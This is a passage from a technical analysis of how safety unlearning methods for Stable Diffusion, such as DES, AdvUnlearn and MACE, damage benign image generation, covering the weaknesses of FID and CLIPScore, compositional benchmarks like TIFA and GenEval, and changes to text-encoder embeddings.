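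SafeText would also be a good test of the whole argument, because it is a point-wise method that changes benign images relatively little, with an LPIPS of 0.218 on COCO captions against 0.512 for AdvUnlearn. If it got counts and colours right as often as the original model, that would suggest tighter point-wise matching is enough. Hu and colleagues judged benign images only by LPIPS and FID, neither of which measures whether counts and colours are correct.

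### Why relations cannot replace positions

A loss that compared only the relations between embeddings would also be insufficient, because it would be zero if the same rotation were applied to every embedding. The spread ratio would be exactly 1 and every prompt would keep the same neighbours, but the frozen denoising network would receive unfamiliar inputs.

Point-wise and relational losses complement each other. When the embeddings of two prompts each turn by 18.2 degrees, the point-wise loss is 0.05 whether they turn together or apart. The cosine between them does not change if the same rotation moves both, but it can fall from 0.90 to 0.47 if they turn apart. Only a relational loss distinguishes these cases, though by itself it would not penalize the shared rotation, however large it was.

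Something similar happens when developers keep training CLIP on new data. *Continual Vision-Language Representation Learning with Off-Diagonal Information* (2023) describes training a CLIP model on COCO and then on further datasets in sequence. It divides the resulting changes into rotation within the text or image space and deviation between the two spaces, and links both to worse performance at matching pictures with captions. The parallel is imperfect because both halves of CLIP kept training, whereas the denoising network in DES is frozen and cannot adapt.

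### The same idea in knowledge distillation

The distinction between point-wise and relational matching predates safety unlearning. It comes from knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network, usually a smaller one, learns to imitate a trained "teacher". In *Relational Knowledge Distillation*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2019) observed that most earlier methods matched the student's output for each example to the teacher's output for the same example. They called this approach "point-wise" and proposed matching the relations between outputs instead. An earlier method, DarkRank, had transferred the ranking of similarities between images. A 2025 survey of model compression, *Optimizing LLMs for Resource-Constrained Environments*, listed relation-based distillation as one of the main forms.

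Park and colleagues used two relational losses. The distance loss compares the student's distance between two examples with the teacher's, after dividing each by the average distance in its own batch:

$$\psi_D(t_i,t_j)=\frac{\lVert t_i-t_j\rVert}{\mu}$$

Here $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the teacher's outputs for two examples, and $\mu$ is the average distance. The student's value is computed the same way from the student's outputs and their average distance. The angle loss takes three examples and compares the angle they form at one corner in the teacher's outputs with the same angle in the student's. Neither loss requires the student to put any example where the teacher put it.

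The clearest gain came in image retrieval, where the network has to place pictures of the same category near each other. On Cars 196, a dataset of car models, the teacher's nearest match was correct for 77.17 percent of test images. A smaller student reached 82.50 percent when trained only with the two relational losses, compared with 68.79 percent with ordinary training and 73.10 percent with FitNet, which matches features point by point before ordinary training. Retrieval depends entirely on relative positions, so it is the most favourable case for a relational loss.

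Image classification results were less favourable to the relational losses. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, ordinary training gave 71.26 percent accuracy. Adding the relational losses gave 72.97 percent, adding standard point-wise distillation gave 74.26, and adding both gave 74.66. The gain from adding both rather than distillation alone is small, and the paper gives no error bars for it. Park and colleagues warn that relational losses are inadequate alone where the individual output values matter. Those values matter for a text encoder that feeds a frozen denoising network.

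Park and colleagues also found that the student trained on cars did much worse at retrieval on other kinds of images, such as birds and dogs, while the teacher stayed close to the level of its pretrained features. They conclude that relational training adapted the student strongly to its training domain and made it generalise less well. An encoder learning from 6,911 scene descriptions might likewise do worse on short prompts about giraffes and bottles, although a benign loss that also holds each prompt near its old position should limit this.

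These two losses also would not detect every change that Yousaf and colleagues describe. In the contraction example, every distance shrinks by 11 percent. The average distance shrinks by the same proportion, so dividing by it cancels the change. The angles between triples of prompts also stay the same. Both of Park and colleagues' losses would therefore be zero even though a fifth of the spread had disappeared, and an encoder trained with them would need a separate term to prevent contraction.

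## How the damage shows in images when the usual metrics miss it

Small embedding errors can change the relations between prompts, but only the generated images can show whether a prompt for three retrievers produces two. Developers of safety methods rarely checked for such mistakes. Yousaf and colleagues tabulated how the papers behind 12 methods measured performance on benign requests. Every paper used FID, CLIPScore or both, mostly on COCO captions. The SLD paper also included a human study, and the STEREO paper used unsafe prompts even to measure benign performance. The table lists no test of counts, colours or positions.

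### What FID and CLIPScore compute

FID, short for Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two collections of images. Software passes each image through Inception, an older image classifier, and records the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before it picks a label. It then calculates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these numbers for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

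$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows when the average image differs, and the second when the variety of images differs. The formula doesn't use the prompts, so shuffling the captions of 10,000 generated images would leave FID unchanged. FID can even improve while a model gets worse at following prompts, if its images become more like the reference photographs.

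CLIPScore does use the prompt. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed it for judging image captions without human-written captions to compare them with, and found that it agreed with human ratings better than older metrics did. CLIP turns the text into one vector $c$ and the image into one vector $v$. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula as

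$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),0)$$

Papers on safety unlearning seem to leave out the 2.5 and multiply the cosine by 100, which would explain why their scores are around 26.

The CLIP score is a single cosine similarity for the whole scene, and it doesn't explicitly count objects or check that each colour is on the right object. Yousaf and colleagues add that CLIP itself is weak at both tasks. Stable Diffusion v1.4 also encodes prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so a detail that CLIP represents poorly could be wrong in the image without lowering the score.

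Their direct evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They averaged CLIPScore within each type of TIFA question for images from DES, and got about 0.30 for every type, including food, where TIFA showed a large loss. But this compares the *level* of CLIPScore after unlearning with the *fall* in TIFA. Food prompts might have scored higher than the others before unlearning, so they would also need the original model's CLIPScore for each type to show that CLIPScore missed the loss.

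### Tests that check one detail at a time

TIFA turns a prompt into questions, and a model that can interpret images answers them from the generated image. The score is the share of correct answers. *TIFA* (2023) took its prompts from COCO captions and three existing prompt collections, generated the questions automatically, and used a question-answering model to filter out bad ones. The full benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions (about 6.3 per prompt), of which 17,226 have two possible answers and 8,603 are multiple choice.

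One of the TIFA prompts is "A small blue book sitting on a large red book". Questions in TIFA's style might look like this (they are an illustration, not the benchmark's own list):

| Question | Type | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a book? | Object | Yes |
| How many books are there? | Counting | Two |
| What colour is the smaller book? | Colour | Blue |
| What colour is the larger book? | Colour | Red |
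| Are the books different sizes? | Attribute | Yes |
| Is the smaller book on top of the larger one? | Spatial | Yes |

A picture of a small red book on a large red book would get five out of six, or 83 percent. One wrong colour therefore lowers a prompt's score by about 17 points, but it changes the average over thousands of prompts much less.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, 2023) is stricter and simpler. It uses an object detector to find the objects in each picture and other vision models to check properties such as colour. A picture for the prompt "a photo of three giraffes" passes if the detector finds exactly three and fails otherwise. *RAISE* (2026) lists GenEval's 553 prompts in six categories: single objects, two objects, counting, colours, position and attribute binding (giving each of two objects its own colour). *ReNO* (2024) describes the usual procedure as generating images from four random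 seeds per prompt and averaging the results.

*T2I-CompBench++* (2023) covers more kinds of detail, with 300 test prompts in each of eight sub-categories: colour, shape, texture, two-dimensional spatial relations, three-dimensional spatial relations, non-spatial relations, numeracy and complex scenes. Different sub-categories use different scoring tools.

### The re-test of existing methods

Yousaf and colleagues tested eight existing methods with TIFA and GenEval. They also computed FID and CLIPScore on 10,000 images generated from COCO prompts. The table repeats each method's average attack success rate for comparison.

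| Model | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA | GenEval | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 67.6 |
| RECE | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 | 18.1 |
| SLD | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
| STEREO | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 46.7 | 2.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 54.2 | 0.4 |
| MACE | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 36.2 | 7.4 |
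| SafeR-CLIP | 32.31 | 22.4 | 60.7 | 39.5 | 35.1 |
| Safe-CLIP | 33.40 | 22.3 | 60.1 | 39.1 | 38.1 |

DES is the clearest case of damage that FID and CLIPScore miss. Its FID is better than the original model's and its CLIPScore is only one point lower, but its TIFA score falls by 4.7 points, or 6.2 percent of the original score. That is roughly one more wrong answer about the images for every three or four prompts.

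The losses are uneven. With DES, the score on questions about food falls from 84.1 to 71.1, a drop of 13.0 points. The score falls by 9.1 points on materials, 6.2 on colours, 4.3 on counting and only 1.2 on spatial relations. Wrong or missing food, an obvious error, is therefore a larger part of what DES gets wrong than miscounting, and the miscounted vases that introduce the problem are not typical.

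Food is also the worst category for MACE, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP, with losses of more than 25 points each. MACE doesn't change the text encoder, so contracted embeddings can't explain its loss. Food may just be easy to damage in Stable Diffusion v1.4, whichever part of the model a method changes.

DES does worse on long prompts. Yousaf and colleagues had GPT-4o judge images generated from 100 benign prompts, averaging 66 words, from the DPG-Bench benchmark. The original model scored 56.1, DES 44.5, STEREO 44.7 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. DES lost 21 percent relative to the original model, more than three times its relative loss on TIFA. The exact figure is uncertain with only 100 prompts, but short prompts may well understate the damage.

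### CLIPScore was less misleading than FID

In the re-test, CLIPScore reflects at least some of the damage. It fell from 26.5 to 23.9 for AdvUnlearn and to 22.3 for Safe-CLIP, and neither score should have been read as a sign of intact quality. CLIPScore also ranks the nine models in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between SLD and DES, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.97.

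Even DES fits the pattern. A straight line fitted to the nine models associates one point of CLIPScore with about 4.1 points of TIFA, and DES lost 1.0 point of CLIPScore and 4.7 points of TIFA. The CLIPScore scale seems to have misled people. A useless model would score above zero, so a fall from 26.5 to 25.5 is a larger loss than the 4 percent it appears to be.

Results from Komaei Koma and colleagues indicate how a useless model scores on CLIPScore. The non-spatial relations sub-test in T2I-CompBench++ uses CLIPScore, and Yousaf and colleagues label its column that way. EraseDiff, an unlearning method that ruins the model, lowers the colour score from 0.357 to 0.010 but the non-spatial score only from 0.308 to 0.197. That second drop is about 11 points on the scale where the original model scores 26.5. If 11 points is the usable range, a one-point loss is about a tenth of that range, although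 it is only about a twenty-fifth of the original score. This estimate is rough because the prompts differ.

This defence of CLIPScore only works for averages over thousands of images, and in Yousaf and colleagues' lead example the wrong picture gets the higher score. The correlation also depends heavily on a few badly damaged models. CLIPScore agrees less closely with GenEval. AdvUnlearn and MACE have almost the same CLIPScore, but AdvUnlearn scores 54.2 on GenEval and MACE scores 36.2.

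The same defence does not apply to FID. DES has a better FID than the original model, and AdvUnlearn has a better FID than SLD, although its TIFA score is almost 11 points lower.

### Seventeen ways to remove nudity

Komaei Koma and colleagues tested 17 methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They evaluated all 17 on T2I-CompBench++ and 12 of them on GenEval, after removing prompts that contained the erased concept. Most of these methods alter the denoising network, so the study shows how common the damage is but provides little evidence on whether the text encoder causes it.

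Their results are even stronger evidence against relying on FID. The original model has an FID of 17.87, ACE 18.34 and AdvUnlearn 18.48, so their FID suggests almost no damage from either method and almost no difference between them. On T2I-CompBench++, however, ACE's mean score does not change, while AdvUnlearn's falls by 36.6 percent. AdvUnlearn loses about half its score on colours and on numeracy. FID rises sharply only in the most extreme cases, such as Scissorhands (49.49) and EraseDiff (73.11), where the damage is obvious at a glance.

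Averaged over all 17 methods, the losses by sub-category are:

| Sub-category | Original score | Average score after unlearning | Relative change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, 2D | 0.117 | 0.069 | −41.4 |
| Colour | 0.357 | 0.252 | −29.4 |
| Texture | 0.397 | 0.294 | −26.0 |
| Numeracy | 0.449 | 0.346 | −22.9 |
| Spatial, 3D | 0.299 | 0.240 | −19.7 |
| Complex | 0.313 | 0.258 | −17.6 |
| Shape | 0.326 | 0.294 | −9.9 |
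| Non-spatial | 0.308 | 0.288 | −6.6 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that spatial relations are the most fragile. A few ruined models don't explain this result, because even the median method loses 31 percent of the original score on 2D relations, compared with 15 percent on colour. But the original model was already very bad at 2D relations, so a small absolute loss is a large percentage. Colour, texture and numeracy each lose about twice as much in absolute terms than 2D relations do.

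Percentage losses can mislead when few images were correct to begin with. In GenEval's position category, UCE's 38.5 percent loss is a drop from 13 correct images out of 400 to 8. Yousaf and colleagues left out position and attribute binding for this reason.

Non-spatial relations are reported as the most stable dimension. AdvUnlearn loses only 5.4 percent on them, compared with 52 percent on colour. But non-spatial relations are scored with CLIPScore, so the stability may come from the metric.

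Shape scores rise for most of the methods, by as much as 18.5 percent for RECE. This is more likely due to a low score for the original model than to nudity removal improving shapes. Yousaf and colleagues measured that score at 0.38, against 0.326 here, while the two studies' scores for RECE nearly match. With 0.38 as the baseline, ACE's mean would fall by about 2 percent instead of staying level.

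### Does better erasure cost more?

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a "consistent trade-off" in which stronger erasure goes with worse composition. They measured erasure on 200 unsafe prompts. They also had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt without the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man", and used a question-answering model to score the images generated from the rewritten prompts. This separates damage near the erased concept from damage to unrelated prompts about bananas and dogs.

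| Method | Unlearning accuracy (%) | Far from the target: change in T2I-CompBench++ mean (%) | Near the target: change on neutral rewrites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 100 | −83.7 | −92.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100 | −36.6 | −64.5 |
| ResAlign-s | 100 | −5.7 | −41.4 |
| ResAlign-u | 100 | −2.8 | −11.4 |
| ACE | 99.5 | 0.0 | −14.7 |
| Receler | 95.0 | −6.7 | −4.0 |
| UCE | 93.5 | +1.2 | −1.8 |
| MACE | 89.5 | −16.6 | −36.6 |
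| SPM | 59.0 | +0.4 | −2.9 |
| FMN | 32.0 | −3.5 | −6.6 |

Far from the target, stronger erasure does not always cause more damage. ACE erases almost perfectly with no average loss, and ResAlign-u, the version of ResAlign tuned to preserve utility, erases perfectly with a loss of 2.8 percent. FMN fails on two-thirds of the unsafe prompts and still loses more than either. Among the methods with perfect erasure, the damage ranges from almost none to severe. This may be partly because a model that can no longer draw a person can't draw a naked one, so extreme damage guarantees a good erasure score.

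An average change of zero can also hide losses. ACE's score on 2D relations falls by 31.2 percent, but gains on texture and shape offset the drop.

The trade-off looks more plausible for prompts near the target, where ACE loses 14.7 percent and ResAlign-u loses 11.4 percent. A neutral request for a man shares most of its content with an unsafe one, so a method that suppresses the unsafe request will easily disturb the neutral one. UCE is a counterexample, with 93.5 percent erasure and a loss of only 1.8 percent.

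All 200 prompts in this test are ordinary requests, though, and UCE often fails against adversarial ones. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, Yousaf and colleagues report an attack success rate of 23.6 percent for UCE, compared with 1.4 percent for AdvUnlearn. RECE has the same weakness. It scores 97.5 percent on the direct prompts, but on v1.4 it fails on 36.1 percent of the MMA-Diffusion prompts. Making a model resist attack may do the most damage to its benign outputs. ACE and ResAlign-u would test this best, but neither study tried adversarial prompts on them. Heavy damage also does not ensure safety, since Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP have the lowest TIFA scores and still let through more than a third of the attacks.

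The measured damage near the target also depends on the prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRedir*, kept the unsafe prompt and checked whether the unlearned model still drew a person. The original model did so in 96.6 percent of cases, MACE in 90.2, AdvUnlearn in 77.3 and Receler in 61.0. Receler does badly on this test but loses only 4.0 percent on neutral rewrites, while MACE does well on this test and badly on the rewrites. Neither score should replace the other, because drawing an empty lakeside when asked for a naked woman is a different failure from drawing the wrong scene when asked for a woman.

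### Where the two studies disagree

The largest disagreement is over MACE. Yousaf and colleagues report that its GenEval average falls by 40.5 percent, while Komaei Koma and colleagues report 15.9 percent. Only Komaei Koma and colleagues include position in the average, but this doesn't explain the gap, because MACE still falls by 15.3 percent in their data on the four categories that both studies share.

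The gap is similar on T2I-CompBench++, where the mean for MACE drops by about 35 percent in one study and 16.6 percent in the other. For AdvUnlearn, however, the two studies report nearly the same drops, 10.9 and 10.2 percent on GenEval and about 38 and 36.6 percent on T2I-CompBench++. The tests are evidently reproducible, so the most likely cause of the gap is that the studies used different versions of MACE. Yousaf and colleagues used publicly available checkpoints, while Komaei Koma and colleagues say only that they built every method on the same Stable Diffusion 1.4 backbone.

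The original model's scores also differ between the two studies. On GenEval's 80 counting prompts, it gets 36.9 percent right in one study and 28.1 percent in the other, which is consistent with 118 and 90 correct images out of 320, at four images per prompt. This 8.8-point gap is larger than the 5.6 points that DES loses on the same prompts. Unreported differences in settings can therefore change scores more than unlearning does, so only comparisons within one study are reliable.

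AdvUnlearn's results are puzzling in both studies. It loses about 10 percent on GenEval but well over a third on T2I-CompBench++. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. GenEval uses short prompts such as "a photo of three giraffes", while T2I-CompBench++ mixes fixed templates with natural sentences. If the benign prompts in AdvUnlearn's training resemble GenEval's, the method would preserve performance on the kind of prompts GenEval uses. Neither study tests this explanation, but it could be tested by writing prompts for each benchmark's objects in both styles.

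The ranking of other methods also depends on the test. RECE looks much better than DES on TIFA, losing 2.0 percent against 6.2, but slightly worse on GenEval, losing 7.6 percent against 6.8. A developer who reported only one of these tests could pick the one that favored their method.

### Chance and errors by the judge

Yousaf and colleagues generated one image for each TIFA prompt, used the same random seed (42) for every run, and gave no error bars. Having thousands of prompts makes this less of a problem. In the worst case, where every prompt scores either 0 or 100, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about one point. The real error should be smaller, because most prompts score in between. DES's loss of 4.7 points is well outside this margin, but RECE's loss of 1.5 points may not be.

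Scores for single categories are less reliable. RECE's score on TIFA's shape questions rises from 58.0 to 66.7, which is hard to explain except by chance. On GenEval's counting prompts, the number of correct images falls from 118 to 100 with DES. The standard error of that difference is about 12 images if the two sets of images are independent, so the drop is weak evidence by itself, though scores fall in all four categories.

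Training also introduces chance, which more seeds would not address because each method appears as a single trained model. Training DES again with the data in a different order might produce a different loss, and no one has reported how much the loss varies.

The judge makes mistakes as well. Yousaf and colleagues replaced TIFA's older question-answering model with a newer one, Qwen-3-32B, so their scores aren't comparable with earlier TIFA results. Random mistakes tend to hide damage. Suppose the judge gets a share $e$ of two-answer questions wrong, regardless of the picture. A true accuracy of $p$ then shows up as

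$$p_{\text{observed}}=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

and every difference between models shrinks by the factor $1-2e$. With $e=0.1$, a true loss of 5.9 points would appear as 4.7.

A judge that makes more mistakes on some kinds of picture than others could exaggerate the damage instead. Yousaf and colleagues report that DES, MACE and STEREO produce stylistically distorted images for a prompt about an owl with a graduation cap. A judge or an object detector may fail to recognise a correct object drawn in an unusual style, and the test would then count a change of style as a missing owl. *TIFA* reports that its results hold up across different question-answering models, and Ghosh found strong agreement between GenEval and people, but those checks used ordinary models, not unlearned ones. Asking people to answer the same questions for a few hundred pairs of images would show whether the judge is equally accurate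 on both kinds of picture. Neither study reports such a check.

### What papers on newer models report

Yousaf and colleagues also ran TIFA on Stable Diffusion v2.1. A method called AlignGuard lowered the score from 79.1 to 75.9, while 36.5 percent of attacks still succeeded. Version 2.1 dates from the same year as v1.4, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

Recent papers on newer models can leave the question open because of what they measure. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, diffusion transformers that process text and image tokens together in the same attention layers instead of using a U-Net with cross-attention. For benign prompts, it reports FID, CLIPScore and LPIPS (which measures how different two images look) on 1,000 COCO captions. It calculates FID against the original model's images, so the score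 measures how much the images changed, not how realistic they are.

The six older methods tested on FLUX do no apparent harm as measured by CLIPScore, all scoring within 0.21 of the original model's 30.96. UCE even scores slightly higher than the original and has the best FID of all the methods tested. Yet in one of the paper's example pictures, UCE weakens the spatial relation between a girl, a bowl and a chair. One picture proves nothing about the average, but the paper's metrics cannot count this kind of error. The older methods may do little damage on FLUX simply because they remove little, leaving between 61 and 95 percent of the sexual content that NudeNet detects.

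In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure image quality on Stable Diffusion v1.4 but report only attack success rates for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They also warn that FID depends heavily on the number of images used, and that the field has no standard for that number. They got an FID of 33.3 for ESD with 1,000 images, while Komaei Koma and colleagues got 17.96 with 10,000. Liu and colleagues applied their method to six models related to Stable Diffusion v1.4 and report how well it suppressed the target on each. For benign images, they use FID, CLIPScore and two scores for visual quality.

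These three papers are examples, not a survey, and better tests exist for newer models. Researchers who work on prompt following rather than safety already use GenEval routinely. *RAISE*, a method that refines images over several rounds, scores 0.94 on it. In one respect, damage is easier to measure in a stronger model, because a model that gets most position prompts right has a score that can fall a long way. Stable Diffusion v1.4 gets so few of them right that its score can barely drop.

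However, the prompts may become too easy. *CompAlign* (2025) points out that most prompts in T2I-CompBench++ involve no more than two objects. An unlearned version of a current model could handle such prompts and still fail on a scene with five objects, each with its own colour and position.

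## What has been measured in the embedding space

Image tests show that benign outputs got worse, but not why. To find the cause, Yousaf and colleagues compared the text encoder's embeddings of the same benign prompts before and after safety training. Ahn and Jung had relied on t-SNE plots for this comparison, but Yousaf and colleagues measured the changes numerically and found that the relations between benign prompts had changed substantially.

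### How the measurements work

The procedure needs a set of benign prompts and two encoders, the original and the retrained one. Yousaf and colleagues used the full set of TIFA prompts to measure spread and neighbour overlap, and 400 of them to compare distances. Each encoder turns every prompt into a vector, which is then scaled to length 1.

The next step is to calculate the spread ratio, $R_s=S_\theta/S_0$, where $S_0$ is the spread of the embeddings under the original encoder and $S_\theta$ is their spread under the retrained one. A ratio below 1 means the embeddings have contracted.

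Neighbour overlap compares lists. For each prompt $i$, the original encoder gives a set $N_i^{0}$ of its $K$ nearest neighbours, and the retrained encoder gives another set, $N_i^{\theta}$. The overlap is their Jaccard similarity, the number of prompts in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J_i=\frac{|N_i^{0}\cap N_i^{\theta}|}{|N_i^{0}\cup N_i^{\theta}|}$$

Suppose the five nearest neighbours of "three golden retrievers" are originally "three dogs", "two golden retrievers", "a golden retriever", "puppies on grass" and "four Labradors". After safety training, "a cat" and "three horses" replace "two golden retrievers" and "four Labradors". The two lists share three of seven distinct prompts, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. It would be 0.67 with four shared neighbours and 0.25 with two. If the replacements had been "two Labradors" and "three puppies", the overlap would still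 be 0.43, although that change looks much less harmful.

The last step compares all the distances. Yousaf and colleagues calculated the cosine distance $D(i,j)$, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, for every pair among the 400 prompts. They plotted how much each distance changed:

$$\Delta(i,j)=|D_\theta(i,j)-D_0(i,j)|$$

They also calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks all 79,800 pairs from closest to farthest under each encoder and correlates the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means the order has not changed, and a value near 0 means the two orders are almost unrelated.

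These measures respond to different changes, as four hypothetical cases show:

| Change to the model | Spread ratio | Neighbour overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cosine distance shrinks by a fifth | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| All prompts trade places at random | 1 | near 0 | near 0 |
| All embeddings rotate together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the denoising network changes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows are blind spots. A model could have perfect scores on all three measures and still draw badly.

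### What happened to DES and AdvUnlearn

Yousaf and colleagues give these values for existing methods:

| Encoder | Spread ratio | Neighbour overlap | Rank correlation | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 76.3 |
| DES | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.343 | 71.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.71 | 0.50 | not reported | 63.1 |

The main text of the paper gives 0.72 for AdvUnlearn's spread ratio, a trivial difference.

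DES did more than shrink the space evenly, which would have left the overlap and the rank correlation at 1. An average overlap of 0.52 means that prompts kept, on average, between 52 and 68 percent of their five nearest neighbours, depending on how evenly the changes were spread across prompts. That is far above chance, since two random lists of five from 4,081 prompts would almost never share an entry.

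The rank correlation of 0.343 looks worse than the overlap. Random changes in distance, unrelated to the original distances, would have to vary more than two and a half times as much as those distances to produce a correlation this low. But most of the 79,800 pairs are of largely unrelated prompts. Even if every prompt had five close neighbours, at most 2,000 pairs, or 2.5 percent, would be close. The correlation therefore mostly reflects whether, for example, a giraffe is still farther from a pizza than from a train. It is unclear how much the denoising network depends on that order.

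It is also unclear how large a change is normal. Any fine-tuning disturbs some neighbourhoods, and Yousaf and colleagues don't report the overlap for an encoder trained on something harmless, or for the unsafe prompts that DES moves on purpose. *Keep It CALM* (2026) compares changes in unsafe and harmless embeddings for a different intervention. It takes embeddings from an unchanged text encoder, removes the part that lies in a subspace built from unsafe terms, and rescales the result. Unsafe embeddings changed most, while harmless ones, including those on topics close to the unsafe ones, were relatively well preserved. The pattern was similar for the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, a larger encoder used in SDXL, and T5, a text encoder from another family, although T5 preserved less overall. These results don't show how selective DES is, but the same comparison applied to DES would.

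### Comparing methods

Yousaf and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between spread and TIFA across methods, and say that Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP follow the same trend. With only four retrained encoders in total, almost any measure that gets worse from the mildest method to the harshest will correlate with TIFA.

For the two methods with printed values, the loss in TIFA score is not closely proportional to the loss in spread ratio. DES lost 0.20 of its spread ratio and 4.7 TIFA points. At the same rate, AdvUnlearn's loss of 0.29 would mean losing about 7 points, but it lost 13.2. Neighbour overlap explains the gap even less, since it differs by only 0.02 between the two methods while their TIFA scores differ by 8.5 points. The order of the two methods can also reverse on other tests. AdvUnlearn gets 72.9 percent of GenEval's colour prompts right, compared with 68.9 percent for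 DES.

AdvUnlearn's benign loss may be part of the reason, because it constrains the denoising network's outputs rather than the embeddings. The same spread ratio could then mean different things for AdvUnlearn and DES.

A more basic problem is that strong training could cause both contraction and bad pictures without the contraction causing the bad pictures. Yousaf and colleagues do not report the obvious rival measure, the average cosine between each benign prompt's new and old embeddings, which the point-wise loss controls. If that cosine predicted the drop in TIFA score as well as spread and overlap do, there would be little reason to blame the relations between prompts in particular. If it were low, point-wise matching would have failed to keep benign embeddings close to their old values, which is a different problem from the one they propose.

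### Comparing categories within DES

The category results avoid part of this problem because every category uses the same encoder with the same training. Yousaf and colleagues calculated the spread ratio and the neighbour overlap, with five neighbours, for each TIFA category under DES. Food has the lowest spread ratio, 0.68, and the largest TIFA loss, 13.0 points (13.4 in the paper's appendix). The materials category also has a low spread ratio and a large loss. Spatial prompts keep more of their neighbours, and their TIFA score drops little.

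Across the categories, the fall in TIFA has a Pearson correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbour overlap, so categories with less spread or overlap tended to lose more. Both correlations are strong, but they are based on about eleven points. If the categories were independent, the usual 95 percent intervals would run from −0.54 to −0.96 for spread and from −0.65 to −0.97 for overlap. These data are not enough to tell which of the two matters more.

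Food also strongly affects the result. Its TIFA loss accounts for 55 percent of the total squared deviation from the average across all eleven categories. Five of the others (animals, locations, counting, shape and activities) lost between 4.3 and 4.7 points, so there is hardly any difference among them for geometry to explain. The shape score is also very noisy. All but one of the published shape scores are multiples of 1/69, which suggests that the category has only 69 questions. If so, DES's loss of 4.4 points on shape amounts to only three questions.

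The categories are awkward for this purpose because TIFA assigns them to questions, and one prompt can have questions of several types. Yousaf and colleagues don't explain how they categorized such prompts. If some prompts were counted in several categories, the eleven points share data and are not independent.

This matters most for counting. Food prompts share a topic, so their spread roughly measures how distinct different foods remain. Counting prompts can be about giraffes, vases or trucks, and their spread depends mostly on those subjects. The spread could stay at 1 even if the embeddings of "two giraffes" and "three giraffes" became identical. So we can't determine from the category measurements whether DES miscounts because the embeddings of different numbers have moved closer together.

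### The same pattern in a method that leaves the encoder alone

MACE and STEREO leave the text encoder unchanged, so their spread ratio and neighbour overlap are exactly 1, but MACE still loses 13.7 TIFA points and STEREO loses 6.4. Contraction is therefore at most one of several causes of damage.

The category correlations can also be tested with MACE. The table uses the category scores that Yousaf and colleagues published, and its last row gives the correlations calculated from those scores.

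| Category | DES loss | MACE loss | STEREO loss | AdvUnlearn loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 13.0 | 29.2 | 4.7 | 15.4 |
| Materials | 9.1 | 14.8 | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| Colours | 6.2 | 17.4 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| Objects | 5.7 | 16.0 | 7.2 | 11.8 |
| Activities | 4.7 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 18.3 |
| Locations | 4.4 | 10.2 | 2.9 | 10.1 |
| Shape | 4.4 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 20.3 |
| Animals | 4.3 | 14.1 | 7.4 | 13.2 |
| Counting | 4.3 | 8.1 | 1.7 | 19.1 |
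| Attributes | 2.2 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 11.6 |
| Spatial | 1.2 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| Correlation with DES | 1 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

MACE's losses predict DES's losses as well as DES's neighbour overlap does, even though MACE did not move any embeddings. The correlation is still 0.74 when food is excluded. Some other property of these categories, such as how the original model draws them, may make them fragile under both methods. DES's embeddings might contract most in the same categories without causing the damage.

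STEREO's losses don't follow this pattern, so the fragility is not universal. But the MACE result makes the category correlations much weaker evidence of a cause. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) gives another reason to look beyond the text encoder. It found no measurable overlap between concepts in FLUX's T5 embeddings for any of five erasure targets, and concluded that entanglement in the denoising network need not come from the encoder.

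AdvUnlearn could provide a better test of whether contraction drives the damage, because its pattern of losses across categories is unrelated to that of DES. If contraction is the cause, AdvUnlearn's embeddings should have contracted most for shape, counting and activities, where its losses are largest. Yousaf and colleagues report category-level geometry only for DES, but calculating it for AdvUnlearn would take little compute.

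Images alone can't show whether a model's embeddings have collapsed. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe manifold distortion or collapse in badly damaged models, but they infer it from images and don't measure it in the embeddings. AdvUnlearn often ignores the first objects in a prompt that names several, and SalUn falls back on repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls. The brick walls look as if different prompts had ended up with nearly the same embedding, but SalUn changes the denoising network, so the prompt embeddings are as far apart as they were before unlearning.

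### What happens during training

Yousaf and colleagues also tracked DES's spread ratio during training and found that it fell sharply at first, then partly recovered. A plausible explanation is that the benign loss barely penalizes the first small movement, so the unsafe loss first moves all the prompts, and the benign loss then pulls the harmless ones partway back.

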